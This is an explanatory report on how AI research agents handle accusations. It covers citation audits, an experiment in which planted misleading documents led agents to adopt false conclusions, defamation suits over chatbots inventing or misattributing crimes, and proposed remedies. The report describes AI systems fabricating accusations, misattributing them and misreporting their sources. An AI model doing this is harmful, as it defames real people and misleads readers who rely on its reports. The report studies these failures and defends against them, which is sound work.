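The sources supported 45% of Gemini's claims in that format, but Gemini misreported its sources in only a minority of the rest. For 43% of the claims, the link was broken, too general or led to a page that changes, so the researchers could not check them. Of the claims they could check, the sources supported about 79%, compared with only 47% for Grok.

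The audit separates numerical claims from descriptive ones, which would include a sentence about a lawsuit. The reports averaged only two to five descriptive claims each, so the results are mainly about figures such as revenue and earnings. The researchers did not divide descriptive claims into allegations and findings.

They rated the websites for credibility, not independence. Their high-trust group contains the SEC's website, Reuters, CNBC and companies' own investor-relations sites. The low-trust group includes the social network X and Seeking Alpha, a site where investors publish their own analysis. An agent that took every claim about Quillmar from Quillmar's investor pages would therefore get a perfect credibility score. This is defensible for revenue, since a company that misstates its accounts to investors risks serious legal trouble, but much less so for a claim like "the safest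 home battery on sale".

Rating a whole website also hides differences between its pages. The SEC's site hosts companies' filings about themselves as well as the SEC's accusations and orders, and all would get the same rating.

All four agents set share-price targets that were too high on average. Three months later, the targets in the Firm A format were between 10% and 34% above the actual prices, compared with 8% for the human analysts. The agents may have copied optimism from company sources, but the study didn't test for this, and the human analysts' targets were also too high.

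### Different audits, different rankings

Citation scores also vary with the audit. Haque and colleagues quote results from DeepResearch Bench, an earlier set of 100 research tasks whose scoring includes citation accuracy. Readers can compare these results with those of the two audits that tested agents from the same companies.

| Agent | DeepResearch Bench | *DeepTRACE* | *Deep FinResearch Bench* (A / B) |
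|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 90% | 58% | 76% / 81% |
| Grok | 84% | Not tested | 53% / 41% |
| Gemini | 81% | 50% | 70% / 45% |
| OpenAI | 78% | 79% | 86% / 83% |

OpenAI's agent ranked last of the four in the first column and highest in the others. The companies updated their products between audits, and the auditors used different questions, checkers and rules. A figure such as "90% citation accuracy" therefore means little without the name of the test. On *DRACO*, Perplexity's benchmark, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). The same paper notes that *DRACO*'s criteria for law and medicine carry the most penalties, so a general score could overstate how well an agent would do on a report about a lawsuit.

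### Accurate citations to a misleading page

An agent can also accurately cite a page that is wrong. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested how often agents accept such pages' claims. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and had a model write documents supporting it. They added these documents to private search results, so none reached the public web.

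Six combinations of open-source agent and language model never reached the false conclusions when they were given no misleading documents. When one misleading document was in the search results, they adopted its false conclusion in 54.7% of reports on average. Google's Gemini Deep Research, which received the document as a file and could also search the web, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports.

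The models that ran the agents could identify misleading documents when asked to check them, but often accepted the same documents during a research task. Before the experiment, five models with web search checked each document, and the researchers kept only those that all five classified as misleading. Three of those five models later ran the agents. Extra instructions to verify evidence usually reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

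The 54.7% shows that an agent can accept an answer from one source even when nothing else on the web supports it. It does not estimate how often agents believe companies or plaintiffs, because the documents were fabricated and the researchers knew the documents' conclusions were false. Most press releases are at least partly true, and a complaint may turn out to be right.

This study's scoring rule suits allegations better than the citation audits' rules do. Zhu and colleagues counted a report only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it merely mentioned or quoted it. Under that rule, "Quillmar misled buyers" would count as adopting the accusation, but "the regulator alleges that Quillmar misled buyers" would not. An auditor could give agents real complaints instead of fabricated documents and apply the same rule, which would count unattributed accusations that pass the "according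 to" test.

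## Court cases over false accusations by AI systems

A citation audit can show that an agent accused someone without support, but it doesn't include the accused's side. Several people and companies have sued, or threatened to sue, over what an AI system wrote about them. Their cases document what the system wrote, what the sources contained and sometimes how the accusation harmed them. Judges have also begun to decide who is legally responsible when an AI system makes an accusation.

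### What the systems wrote

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarize a real complaint. ChatGPT replied that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from a gun-rights organization where he was chief financial officer. Walters had never held that post and the complaint did not accuse him of anything, according to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), a Taiwanese guide for people whom an AI system calls criminals. ChatGPT named its source and presented the embezzlement as an allegation rather than a fact, but it had made the allegation up.

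Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a similar complaint about Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results. According to the overview, as quoted in Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the state's attorney general was suing the company "due to allegations of deceptive sales practices". Wolf River says the attorney general never sued it. He had sued several other solar companies, according to Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025), so the overview seems to have attached a real accusation to the wrong company.

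Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, said in 2023 that ChatGPT had described him as convicted and jailed over a bribery scandal. He was the whistleblower who had exposed the scandal. In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac claimed that an AI Overview described him as convicted of sexual assault and of luring a child online, and as listed on the national sex offender registry. He said he learned of it when a First Nation in Nova Scotia confronted him with the summary and cancelled his concert. The First Nation later apologized publicly, according to the Canadian radio station CKOM.

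The longest list of statements comes from Robby Starbuck, a US conservative activist. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the judge, Adams (2026), lists 22 statements that Starbuck says Google's AI tools made about him between August and October 2025. Eight are about accusations by other people, such as "multiple women", and some of these also mention criminal charges. Nine state misconduct as fact, four give him a conviction, a guilty plea or a criminal record, and one mixes accusation with fact. Starbuck alleges that all 22 statements and the sources given for them are fabricated. Google does not contend that the statements are true.

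In Germany, two related publishing companies objected to Google's AI overviews about their online shop, Verlagshaus24. The overviews appeared in January 2026 when someone searched for the shop together with a word for "scam" that Google's autocomplete suggested. One began, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". The source Google cited was a law firm's warning about other companies, and Munich Regional Court I (2026) found that the warning didn't mention the publishers.

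| Dispute | Closest error | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v OpenAI, Georgia | Accusation invented | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v Google, Minnesota | Accusation pinned on the wrong party | Sent back to state court, January 2026 |
| Starbuck v Google, Delaware | Accusation invented | Motion to dismiss denied, July 2026 |
| Two publishers v Google, Munich | Accusation pinned on the wrong party, perhaps with lost attribution | Injunction against Google, May 2026; Google said it would appeal |
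| MacIsaac v Google, Ontario | Accusation invented, unless the convictions were another man's | MacIsaac ended the suit, July 2026 |
| Hood and OpenAI, Australia | Accusation pinned on the wrong party | Hood never sued |

For Walters and Wolf River, 報新聞 had found no report of an appeal or of a ruling on the merits by 15 November 2026.

### Whether a reader would take the answer as fact

The Georgia court granted OpenAI summary judgment, ending the case without a trial. One of its reasons was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) attributes this conclusion to the disclaimers telling users that ChatGPT sometimes gets things wrong, and to Riehl's admission that he hadn't believed the answer.

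OpenAI's position is strong on those facts, because the only reader in the case was a journalist who had been warned and didn't believe what he read. But a homeowner searching for a solar installer has no complaint to check the summary against and no particular reason to doubt it. Wolf River alleges that one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract because of what Google had displayed, even after the chief executive told the customer it was false.

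Google made a similar argument against Starbuck, but Adams would not rule on it yet. Starbuck's complaint doesn't mention any disclaimer, and Adams had no evidence of what the warnings said or who saw them. The Georgia court, by contrast, ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. Delaware law also differs in that a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that anyone believed the statement, only that a third party would understand it as defamatory.

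Google told the Munich court that users know they shouldn't trust AI answers blindly and can follow the links to check them. The court rejected this argument outright, saying that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this principle to protect people from misleading front-page headlines, since many readers never open the newspaper. The overviews made sense on their own and carried no sign that they might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link.

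A general disclaimer is also a poor substitute for attribution. It applies equally to a company's address and an accusation of fraud, so readers can't tell from it which sentence to check.

### Fault and notice

In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove *actual malice*, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person can usually win by proving negligence. Both tests are awkward to apply to a chatbot, because nobody at the company wrote the statement or saw it before the user did.

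OpenAI called Walters a nationally known public figure in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024). Walters argued that OpenAI had acted with malice because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. The court disagreed, saying in a passage quoted by Adams that Walters had no evidence that "anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this output would probably be false. Walters also failed to prove negligence or any damage. If knowing in general that a system makes mistakes were enough, OpenAI would be at fault for every false answer, however much it had done to prevent them. But the ruling leaves a public figure with little recourse if they discover the accusation only after someone has read it.

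Starbuck says he warned Google beforehand. According to his complaint, he posted about false statements from Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, in December 2023 and February 2024, and a Google employee corresponded with him about them. He says he also wrote to Google twice in the summer of 2025, and that its legal department received both letters before the first of the 22 statements. Google objected that the complaint did not give the letters' contents, and that Starbuck had to show that the people responsible for the outputs acted with malice. Adams held that the letters might have identified the same falsehoods and might have reached those people, which was enough for the case to continue.

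She also let Starbuck rely on the chatbot's statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately engineered a bias against people like him. Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to believe what the chatbot said about Google while disbelieving what it said about him. The objection is a good one and may well succeed later, because a chatbot can produce such statements without any record of its users or its design. Adams called the bias theory "sensational" but refused to disregard it before the parties had exchanged evidence.

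Her ruling is therefore weaker than a federal court's refusal to dismiss, which requires a plausible claim. In Delaware, it only has to be reasonably conceivable that the plaintiff could win. Google had also agreed to assume, for this motion, that an AI system's output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that question. According to a brief filed in Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), that court also refused to dismiss Walters's case in January 2024, 16 months before it ruled against him.

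Wolf River may have an easier time proving fault. *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, notes that the company appears not to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of lost business, which makes its case "considerably stronger" than some earlier ones. Wolf River's own estimates of the damage rose from $24.7 million in a letter of March 2025 to between $110 million and $210 million that June. These are self-interested claims that no court has tested. The only ruling the post describes concerns a deadline. Google had 30 days after receiving the March letter to move the case to federal court but took almost three months, so the federal judge sent it back to state court.

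The Munich publishers asked for an injunction, which doesn't require proof of fault under German law. But notice was still at issue, because German courts hold a search engine liable for other people's pages only once it knows of an obvious violation. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026, and a search on 10 February produced a text much like the originals. Google replied to the letter that it could not process the complaint at that address and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

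### Whose statement a summary is

In Munich, Google mainly argued that it had made no statement about the publishers. It said that an AI Overview automatically displays information from other websites, as a search engine does, without Google adopting that information as its own. Courts have good reasons to protect search engines. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2018 that nobody could expect an operator to check every page before listing it, since the internet would be unusable without search.

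The Munich court held that the overviews were Google's own statements, because Google's system had evaluated several websites and written an answer in its own words, with a structure found on none of them: a "yes", a list of typical scams and advice on what to do. Most importantly, the overviews linked the publishers to companies that none of the cited pages connected with them. Google could have checked its summary against those pages without contacting anyone, but it can't check whether a third party's website is accurate that way. People can also use the internet without AI Overviews.

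The judges were also concerned that the publishers would have nobody else to sue. The law firm had written only about other companies, so it had not defamed the publishers. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, the victim of a false statement that took some work to disprove would have no remedy against anyone.

The ruling of 28 May 2026 prohibits Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It is a preliminary injunction, so the publishers had to make their case credible but not prove it fully. It awards no damages. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that Google said in June it would appeal. Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the overwhelming majority of AI Overviews are accurate and that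 the decision was not yet final. According to the German law firm SKW Schwarz, this ruling and a second recent German decision share the principle that a provider is liable for AI output which readers would understand as its own statement, although the two courts approached the question differently.

None of these cases involved a research agent, but the Munich reasoning would seem to cover one easily, since much of an agent's purpose is to combine statements from different pages. The reasoning in Walters might favour the operator, since someone who requests a long report can read the warnings and check the links. That defence would be weaker if the user passed the report to colleagues who never saw a disclaimer.

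A user who publishes the report also risks liability, because the repetition rule applies to them and the fair report privilege covers only real proceedings. If Riehl had published that "a complaint accuses Walters of embezzlement", both the accusation and the attribution would have been false. A commentary from AEI, an American think tank, argues that the Walters ruling gives journalists a reason to check AI answers against better sources.

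### Real allegations reported as findings

Most of these disputes are about accusations that nobody had made against the person before the AI system did. None of the six is a clear example of an agent stating a real allegation as fact, as it would if it read a complaint against Quillmar and wrote "Quillmar hid tests."

The Munich case comes closest to a ruling on allegations repeated without attribution. Google submitted reviews and forum posts in which customers complained about the publishers' unfulfilled subscriptions, unjustified payment reminders, poor customer service and changes of name and web address, and argued that the overviews were based on such pages. If so, the overviews partly repeated allegations that customers had really made, without attributing them to customers. "Some customers complain in online reviews that the company ignored their letters" would have kept the attribution,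 but the overviews answered "yes" to a question about fraud. The order covers several statements that resemble the complaints, including that the publishers ignore written inquiries and keep demanding money from customers who have paid. However, the overviews mixed these with accusations against unrelated companies, so the case does not show how a court would treat lost attribution alone.

The purer kind of case might seldom reach a court for several reasons, the first being what the claimant has to prove or risk the other side proving. Wolf River needs to show that the attorney general never sued it, which public records can settle. If Quillmar sued over "Quillmar hid tests", the trial would be about whether it hid them, and Quillmar would have to hand over its files. A company that paid $40 million to settle that question is unlikely to reopen it because an AI system left out the word "alleges".

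The damage would also be hard to separate from damage the original accusation had done. A customer who cancelled an order after reading the agent's report might have cancelled after reading an accurate one. The accused may never notice the error, because, unlike an invented conviction, "Quillmar hid tests" looks much like the headlines the company has been reading for years.

Cost discourages claims of either kind. In 2023 Hood's lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct ChatGPT, but he dropped the idea of suing, mainly because of the expense, according to 報新聞's summary of a Canberra Times report. By then OpenAI had changed how a newer version of ChatGPT described him, and an older version showed an error message when asked about him. A correction removes much of the reason to sue. Google's later overviews likewise included a warning not to confuse the Munich publisher with a similar but dubious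 company.

So the absence of such lawsuits is weak evidence of how common the error is. Hagar and colleagues found dropped attributions in answers about the TikTok case without relying on a lawsuit over those answers.

### Mistakes in the coverage

News and legal websites have made some of the same errors when reporting these cases. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* says that ChatGPT had described Walters as a plaintiff in a lawsuit, but ChatGPT had described him as the accused. Security Management dates the Munich ruling to 12 June, about two weeks after the actual date.

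Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes the case as being about Bard and includes a statement linking Starbuck to a white supremacist. According to Adams's opinion, Starbuck offers the Bard statements as background evidence that Google knew of the problem, but he isn't suing over them. The story also says he "dropped" an earlier case against Meta over its chatbot, but he and Meta had announced a settlement under which he would advise the company on political bias and hallucinations. "Dropped" is not exactly wrong, but a reader could take it to mean that he had changed his mind about the claim.

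Other stories were accurate when published but are now out of date. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* describes MacIsaac's suit for at least $1.5 million as a possible test of who is liable for AI summaries. On 29 July 2026, he filed a notice ending the suit, according to Turtle Island News' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*. An agent that found only the first story would wrongly report that the case is ongoing. The notice is not a court finding, and it does not show that the overview was accurate or that Google paid him.

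An agent that reads the court's own document avoids these mistakes, but judges sometimes narrate allegations as fact. Judge Adams warns on her second page that she will not always use words like "alleged" and does not mean to endorse the complaint. A few lines later she writes that "Starbuck learned Bard was providing false information". An agent that retrieved only that sentence could wrongly report that a Delaware judge had found that Bard, Google's chatbot, was providing false information.

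### Why the cases cannot give a rate

A lawsuit can prove that a system made an error, but not every lawsuit reaches a finding. In Munich, the court accepted emails and a printout as credible evidence of what the overviews contained. In Delaware and Minnesota, the accounts still come mainly from complaints, which are allegations by plaintiffs seeking damages. The exact prompt also matters, because a user can lead a chatbot to produce almost any statement. Google suggests that this is how Starbuck obtained the statement about engineered bias.

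Even a complete set of proven cases would not show how many answers contained no error. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports at least six AI defamation suits in the United States over about two years. That is very few compared with the number of people who use these systems, but most people never see what an AI system tells someone else about them. Wolf River began to investigate only after its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts, and MacIsaac found out when the people cancelling his concert told him why.

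## Ways to keep source and legal status attached to a claim

Developers of research agents can act before a false accusation does damage and leads to a lawsuit. An agent can lose track of who made an accusation, or of its legal status, when it ranks pages, takes notes, drafts the report or checks it. Researchers have tested remedies for each of these steps, but seldom on accusations.

### Ranking pages by type of source

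Search tools usually rank pages by how well they match the question, so a well-worded press release can outrank a court ruling. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a simple correction that multiplies each page's match score by a reliability score assigned in advance to its type of source. In an invented example, Quillmar's press release matches a question about battery fires at 0.9, and the appeals court's opinion matches at 0.6. If company publicity has a reliability of 0.5 and court opinions have a reliability of 0.9, the release scores 0.45 and the opinion scores 0.54, so the opinion ranks higher.

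The experiment covers only cases where the source type identifies the unreliable documents. Source type is a poor guide to legal status, since a regulator's website can hold both its accusations and its final orders. An agent that ranks company publicity too low may also never read Quillmar's denial, which a fair report has to include.

### Notes with labelled fields

In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon tested whether the layout of a note affects what survives when a model shortens it. Kwon invented 60 claims about office projects, medicine, news and other subjects, and wrote each in two versions with the same content. One version gave the source and certainty in labelled fields, on separate lines below the claim. The other put them in brackets after the claim, as in "Quillmar hid tests (per the regulator; unproven)".

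A model then condensed eight notes at a time into either 25 or 12 words. A reader model received only the result and judged whether it presented the claim as established, presented it as qualified, or omitted it.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim still qualified, labelled fields | 30.3% | 56.1% |
| Claim still qualified, bracketed remark | 14.4% | 40.8% |
| Gain from labelled fields | 15.8 points | 15.3 points |
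| Claims for which fields did better / worse / the same | 37 / 2 / 21 | 30 / 8 / 22 |

Kwon published a prediction before testing 60 new claims on Haiku, and the gain was 15.6 points. Some of the gain came from claims that would otherwise have disappeared, and losing a claim matters less than storing it as bare fact. At the 25-word limit, Haiku stored 28% of the bracketed claims as bare fact and 11% of the labelled ones.

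The labelled notes were slightly longer, so Kwon also padded the bracketed version with an irrelevant sentence until it was the longest of all. The padding didn't help either model, while labels helped both, by 9.7 and 12.8 points. Stating the source and certainty in full sentences worked about as well as the fields, though there were too few data to call the two equal. A simple program can also check the fields. For example, if the source text names a speaker, the source field can't be empty.

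Repairing notes in ordinary prose was less successful. In a pilot with ten notes, Kwon had a model restore the qualifiers it had dropped. The model changed eight notes, but the next round of shortening removed the repairs, and none of the final memories improved.

Labelled fields often failed when sources disagreed. One claim had a single source field that read "sales said Helsinki, the account plan says Berlin", and the model tended to lose disagreements compressed in this way. This is a serious weakness for claims from lawsuits, where the two sides nearly always disagree. Kwon suggests allowing more than one source per claim but hasn't tested it.

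Legal status needs its own field, because the certainty field doesn't suit lawsuits either. Its options are "asserted", "hedged", "rumor" and "unverified". A regulator that files a complaint is neither hedging nor passing on a rumor, so a model might reasonably choose "asserted", and the next model to read the note could treat the accusation as settled.

Even with labels, Haiku dropped the qualification or the whole claim about 70% of the time. The word limits were extremely tight, and in an earlier test with looser limits, the strongest model kept every qualification in both formats. Giving an agent more room for its notes might therefore help as much as labelling them.

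### Drafting from claims tied to their sources

The agent still has to combine its notes into sentences. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, describes a summarizing system that keeps each claim tied to its source through this step. It works in five stages:

1. A language model splits every document into short claims and copies out the exact words behind each one. A program finds those words in the document and records their position.
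2. The system groups claims from different documents that mean the same thing, and marks pairs that contradict each other.
3. It selects the most important groups.
4. A model writes the summary and must end each sentence with the identifiers of the claims it used.
5. Another model checks each sentence against the words it cites. The system repairs or deletes sentences that fail.

The method Guan calls *claim-anchored* lets a reader trace any sentence in the summary to specific words in a source. Guan guarantees only this link, so the words may still not support the sentence, and the source may be wrong.

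One set of news stories that Guan used covered a drug recall. The company said an impurity had come from an outside solvent supplier, but investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration traced the contamination to the company's own plant in Ohio. When a model summarized the stories in the ordinary way, it presented the company's self-interested claim as fact, writing of "an impurity linked to a third-party solvent supplier", and left out the investigators' finding. Guan's system marked the two accounts as a contradiction, and it is configured to report both sides of any conflict it selects.

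On 245 sets of stories, summaries from Guan's system reported both sides of 61% of the conflicts between sources, compared with 18% for ordinary summaries by the same model and 22% for a rival method that picks out source passages before writing. People took an average of 9 seconds to check a claim from Guan's system and 31 seconds to check one from an ordinary summary. Most of that saving came from citing a few words instead of a whole passage, as the rival method also does.

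The system could still drop an allegation's attribution at the first stage, where the model has to produce short claims that make sense alone. It might reduce "the regulator alleges that Quillmar hid tests" to "Quillmar hid tests". Readers would then see the word "alleges" only if they followed the link.

Keeping the attribution could also cause a strict check to miss a dispute, because "The regulator alleges that Quillmar hid tests" and "Quillmar denies hiding tests" are both true. In the recall example, the copied text included "the company said", yet the system scored the pair as a contradiction with 91% confidence. Either the extracted claim had lost those words or the check had not taken them into account.

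An older approach limits how much the model can rewrite. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) describes work from 2023 in which a program picked out a document's main sentences and GPT-3.5 turned them into a readable paragraph. Another program then searched for the source sentences behind each sentence of the paragraph. Analysts judged the support it found for these paragraphs to be stronger than the support it found for summaries that GPT-3.5 had written from the full text.

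### Getting models to weigh their sources

When one side has much better evidence, a report needs to say so as well as present both sides. *DRNOISE* (2026) added a single plausible document, which gave a conflicting answer, to the material an agent could search. The accuracy of one agent, running on GPT-5.4, fell by 48 percentage points.

Asking a model to assess its sources' credibility before it revises an answer may help little. In a small trial reported in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model rated each document's trustworthiness before rewriting its answers, and its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

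More specific instructions had mixed results. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) had six models read workplace chats in which four sources disagreed about a number. In one chat, a source put a company's customer retention between 74.97% and 75.03%, an impossibly narrow margin of error for a sample of 2,400. The models nearly always spotted this flaw when they saw the claim alone, but in the group chats they gave impossible statistics almost as much weight as valid ones.

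Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical checks to make. They measured how closely each model's estimate followed the source, from 0 (it followed the other sources) to 1 (it followed the source completely).

| Model | Impossible statistics: without → with checklist | Valid statistics: without → with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
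| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |

The checklist helped the models tell valid statistics from impossible ones, though it also caused some unjustified doubt. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 lost trust in valid statistics, but they lost more in impossible ones, and the gap between the two widened for all six models. Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that the checklist produced "blanket skepticism" therefore seems too harsh. The checklist was also unrealistically good, because its writer had to know the flaw in advance. A general instruction to think critically had no meaningful effect, and instructions to consider a speaker's motives had only modest success with YouTube advertisements.

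Training is another option. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, trained a small model to grade answers by asking up to six questions in order:

1. Does the main claim cite a relevant page?
2. Do at least two cited sources support it?
3. Are those sources independent of each other?
4. Do the sources conflict, and did the answer notice?
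5. If they conflict, does the answer say which source holds which view? If they agree, does it avoid claiming too much or too little?
6. If they conflict, does the answer weigh their authority, how recent they are and whether they are consistent?

An answer's grade is the number of the first question it fails, or 7 if it passes them all. The authority ranking puts corporate communications below credible news media, which is a rough form of motivational vigilance. None of the questions is about legal status.

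The third question matters because copied stories can look like independent evidence. The researchers examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by Tencent, the Chinese company where several of the researchers work. All had already passed a correctness check, but 33.2% failed the third question.

Zhao and colleagues used the grades to train a model that writes answers from fixed search results. On 512 questions, its average grade from a separate model rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers graded 5 or higher rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. Only 9.8% of answers passed every question, up from 4.9%. Some answers couldn't have passed because the search results didn't contain two independent sources. The grades measure how well an answer uses its evidence, not whether it is true.

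### Checking whether a status still holds

A well-attributed draft can still be out of date. To check an accusation's current status, an agent needs the case's docket (the court's list of filings and rulings) and any later rulings by higher courts. It also needs a date on every claim in its notes so it can tell which of two documents is newer.

*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that about 7.8% of lower-court decisions are reversed on appeal, and calls automatic detection of overturned cases an unresolved problem. Its researchers thought that searching court opinions without knowing which had been overturned was too unreliable for lawyers, so they built their tool to search earlier briefs and internal guidance, some of which warn about overturned cases.

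Dockets are difficult for software to read. *From Docket Minutes to Case Trajectories* (2026) uses criminal court records from Louisiana, where clerks write entries in their own shorthand. A finding of probable cause might be written out in full or shortened to "CFPRC" or "P.C." The researchers wrote rules to sort the entries under 21 labels because they considered general-purpose models unreliable on such text without much extra tuning.

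*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) used a language model to read the documents of 102,721 US civil cases. For each document, the model recorded the stage of the case, whether more proceedings were likely and, if the case was over, who had won. It could also mark an answer as not stated. The researchers counted a result as the outcome if at least 60% of the relevant documents agreed on it. This rule makes sense for statistics on thousands of cases, but a status check should give priority to the latest ruling. If five documents record the verdict against Quillmar and one records its reversal, the 60% rule would still count the verdict as the outcome, even though it no longer stands.

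Lawyers use commercial *citators* such as Shepard's and KeyCite, whose editors flag rulings that later courts have rejected or limited. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested whether language models could do this. The models had to classify how a court treated an earlier case, based on passages from the court's discussion of it. The best model was right 79.1% of the time with five broad categories, and another was right 67.7% of the time with more detailed ones. The second model misclassified the only two reversals in the test. Earlier studies found that commercial citators also missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative rulings.

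Models also had difficulty with full opinions. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models US Supreme Court opinions that explicitly overruled earlier cases, and asked which cases they were. The best model got 73% completely right. When asked only whether one case had overruled the other, GPT-5 wrongly answered no for 55 of the 236 pairs. These models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may do better. A reversal like Quillmar's should also be easier to recognize than an overruled precedent, because an appeals court that reverses a verdict normally says so plainly at the end of its opinion.

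An agent that can search legal databases has an advantage over a model working alone. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs, including invented cases and real cases that did not support the lawyer's point. GPT-5 with search tools caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score was only 55.0%. If both figures cover the same citations, its precision was about 41%, so almost six in ten warnings were false alarms. It needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, and it sometimes failed because it lacked access to court records. Demir and Canbaz had a similar problem when they could get the full text of only 239 of the 329 opinions they wanted from CourtListener, a free database.

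### Screening customers for bad news

Banks have to check their customers for signs of financial crime, which includes searching for negative news stories. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an agent built to do this. The agent reads the top ten search results for a name and assesses whether each page describes the right person, how negative the page is, and how risky the person's activity is. It then gives the person a score from 0 to 1.

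With three models, computer scientists scored an average of no more than 0.03, and people under US sanctions averaged 0.73 to 0.86. People on regulators' watchlists, which include people who were fined or banned, averaged only 0.17 to 0.18. The agent can evidently tell computer scientists from sanctioned people, but the test doesn't show whether it can tell an accusation from a finding.

None of the system's questions cover legal status, and it gives old and new stories equal weight. A customer who was charged in 2019 and acquitted in 2021 could therefore get a high score if most of the stories are about the charge. The questions are in a settings file, so a bank could easily add one about the outcome of a case. Chernakov and colleagues suggest adding court records in future.

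### A record for the battery maker

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes software for Polish public procurement appeals that records each allegation with the law and facts behind it, and marks it as current, withdrawn or accepted by the contracting authority. The software keeps withdrawn allegations as "inactive" so that the final text can mention them without analysing them.

The records below do something similar for Quillmar. They are an illustration, not a tested method.

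| Claim | Speaker | Speaker's interest | Legal status | Date of claim; latest event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quillmar hid tests showing a fire risk. | Safety regulator, in its complaint | Wants to win its case | Alleged, then settled for $40 million without admission; no ruling | March 2022; June 2023 |
| Quillmar did not hide tests. | Quillmar, in a press release | Sells the battery and is defending the suit | Denial of the allegation above | March 2022; June 2023 |
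| A defect in a Quillmar pack caused a house fire. | Jury | None known | Found, then overturned; new trial ordered | May 2024; February 2025 |
| Quillmar makes the safest home battery on sale. | Quillmar, in a press release | Sells the battery | None; no court or regulator has considered it | March 2022; none |

An agent could use the first two records to write: "A safety regulator sued Quillmar in March 2022, alleging that the company hid tests that showed a fire risk. Quillmar denied the allegation and settled in June 2023 for $40 million without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on it." It could use the third to write: "In May 2024 a jury found that a defect in a Quillmar pack had caused a house fire, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in February 2025 and ordered a new trial."

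The accusation and the denial have separate records, so each has its own source field. These sentences don't need to state the speaker's interest, because readers can see that a company denying a claim has a stake in it. But the speaker's interest should affect how much weight the agent gives the slogan in the fourth record.

### Longer reports, false alarms and too much doubt

The two sentences about the regulator's suit contain 39 words, while "Quillmar hid tests showing a fire risk" has seven. The extra length is reasonable for a serious accusation, but a report that treated every claim this way would be tiring to read.

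Guan's claim-anchored summaries also took about eight times as much computing as ordinary ones, and 75 seconds instead of 10 to produce. Guan estimates that a reader makes up the extra time after checking about three claims, so the method suits legal or medical reports better than a quick overview that nobody will check.

Automatic checks create work when they are wrong. The figures from Liu and colleagues imply that six in ten warnings are false, and at that rate users may start to ignore them all. The FACTWASH detector had the same weakness.

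Attribution can also make an established fact sound doubtful. "According to the court, a jury reached a verdict in May 2024" is accurate but implies that somebody disputes it. The grading method by Zhao and colleagues would penalize an answer that was too cautious about something its sources agreed on. An agent could avoid this by using its records to name the speaker only when another record contradicts the claim, the speaker has a stake in it, or the claim is an accusation.

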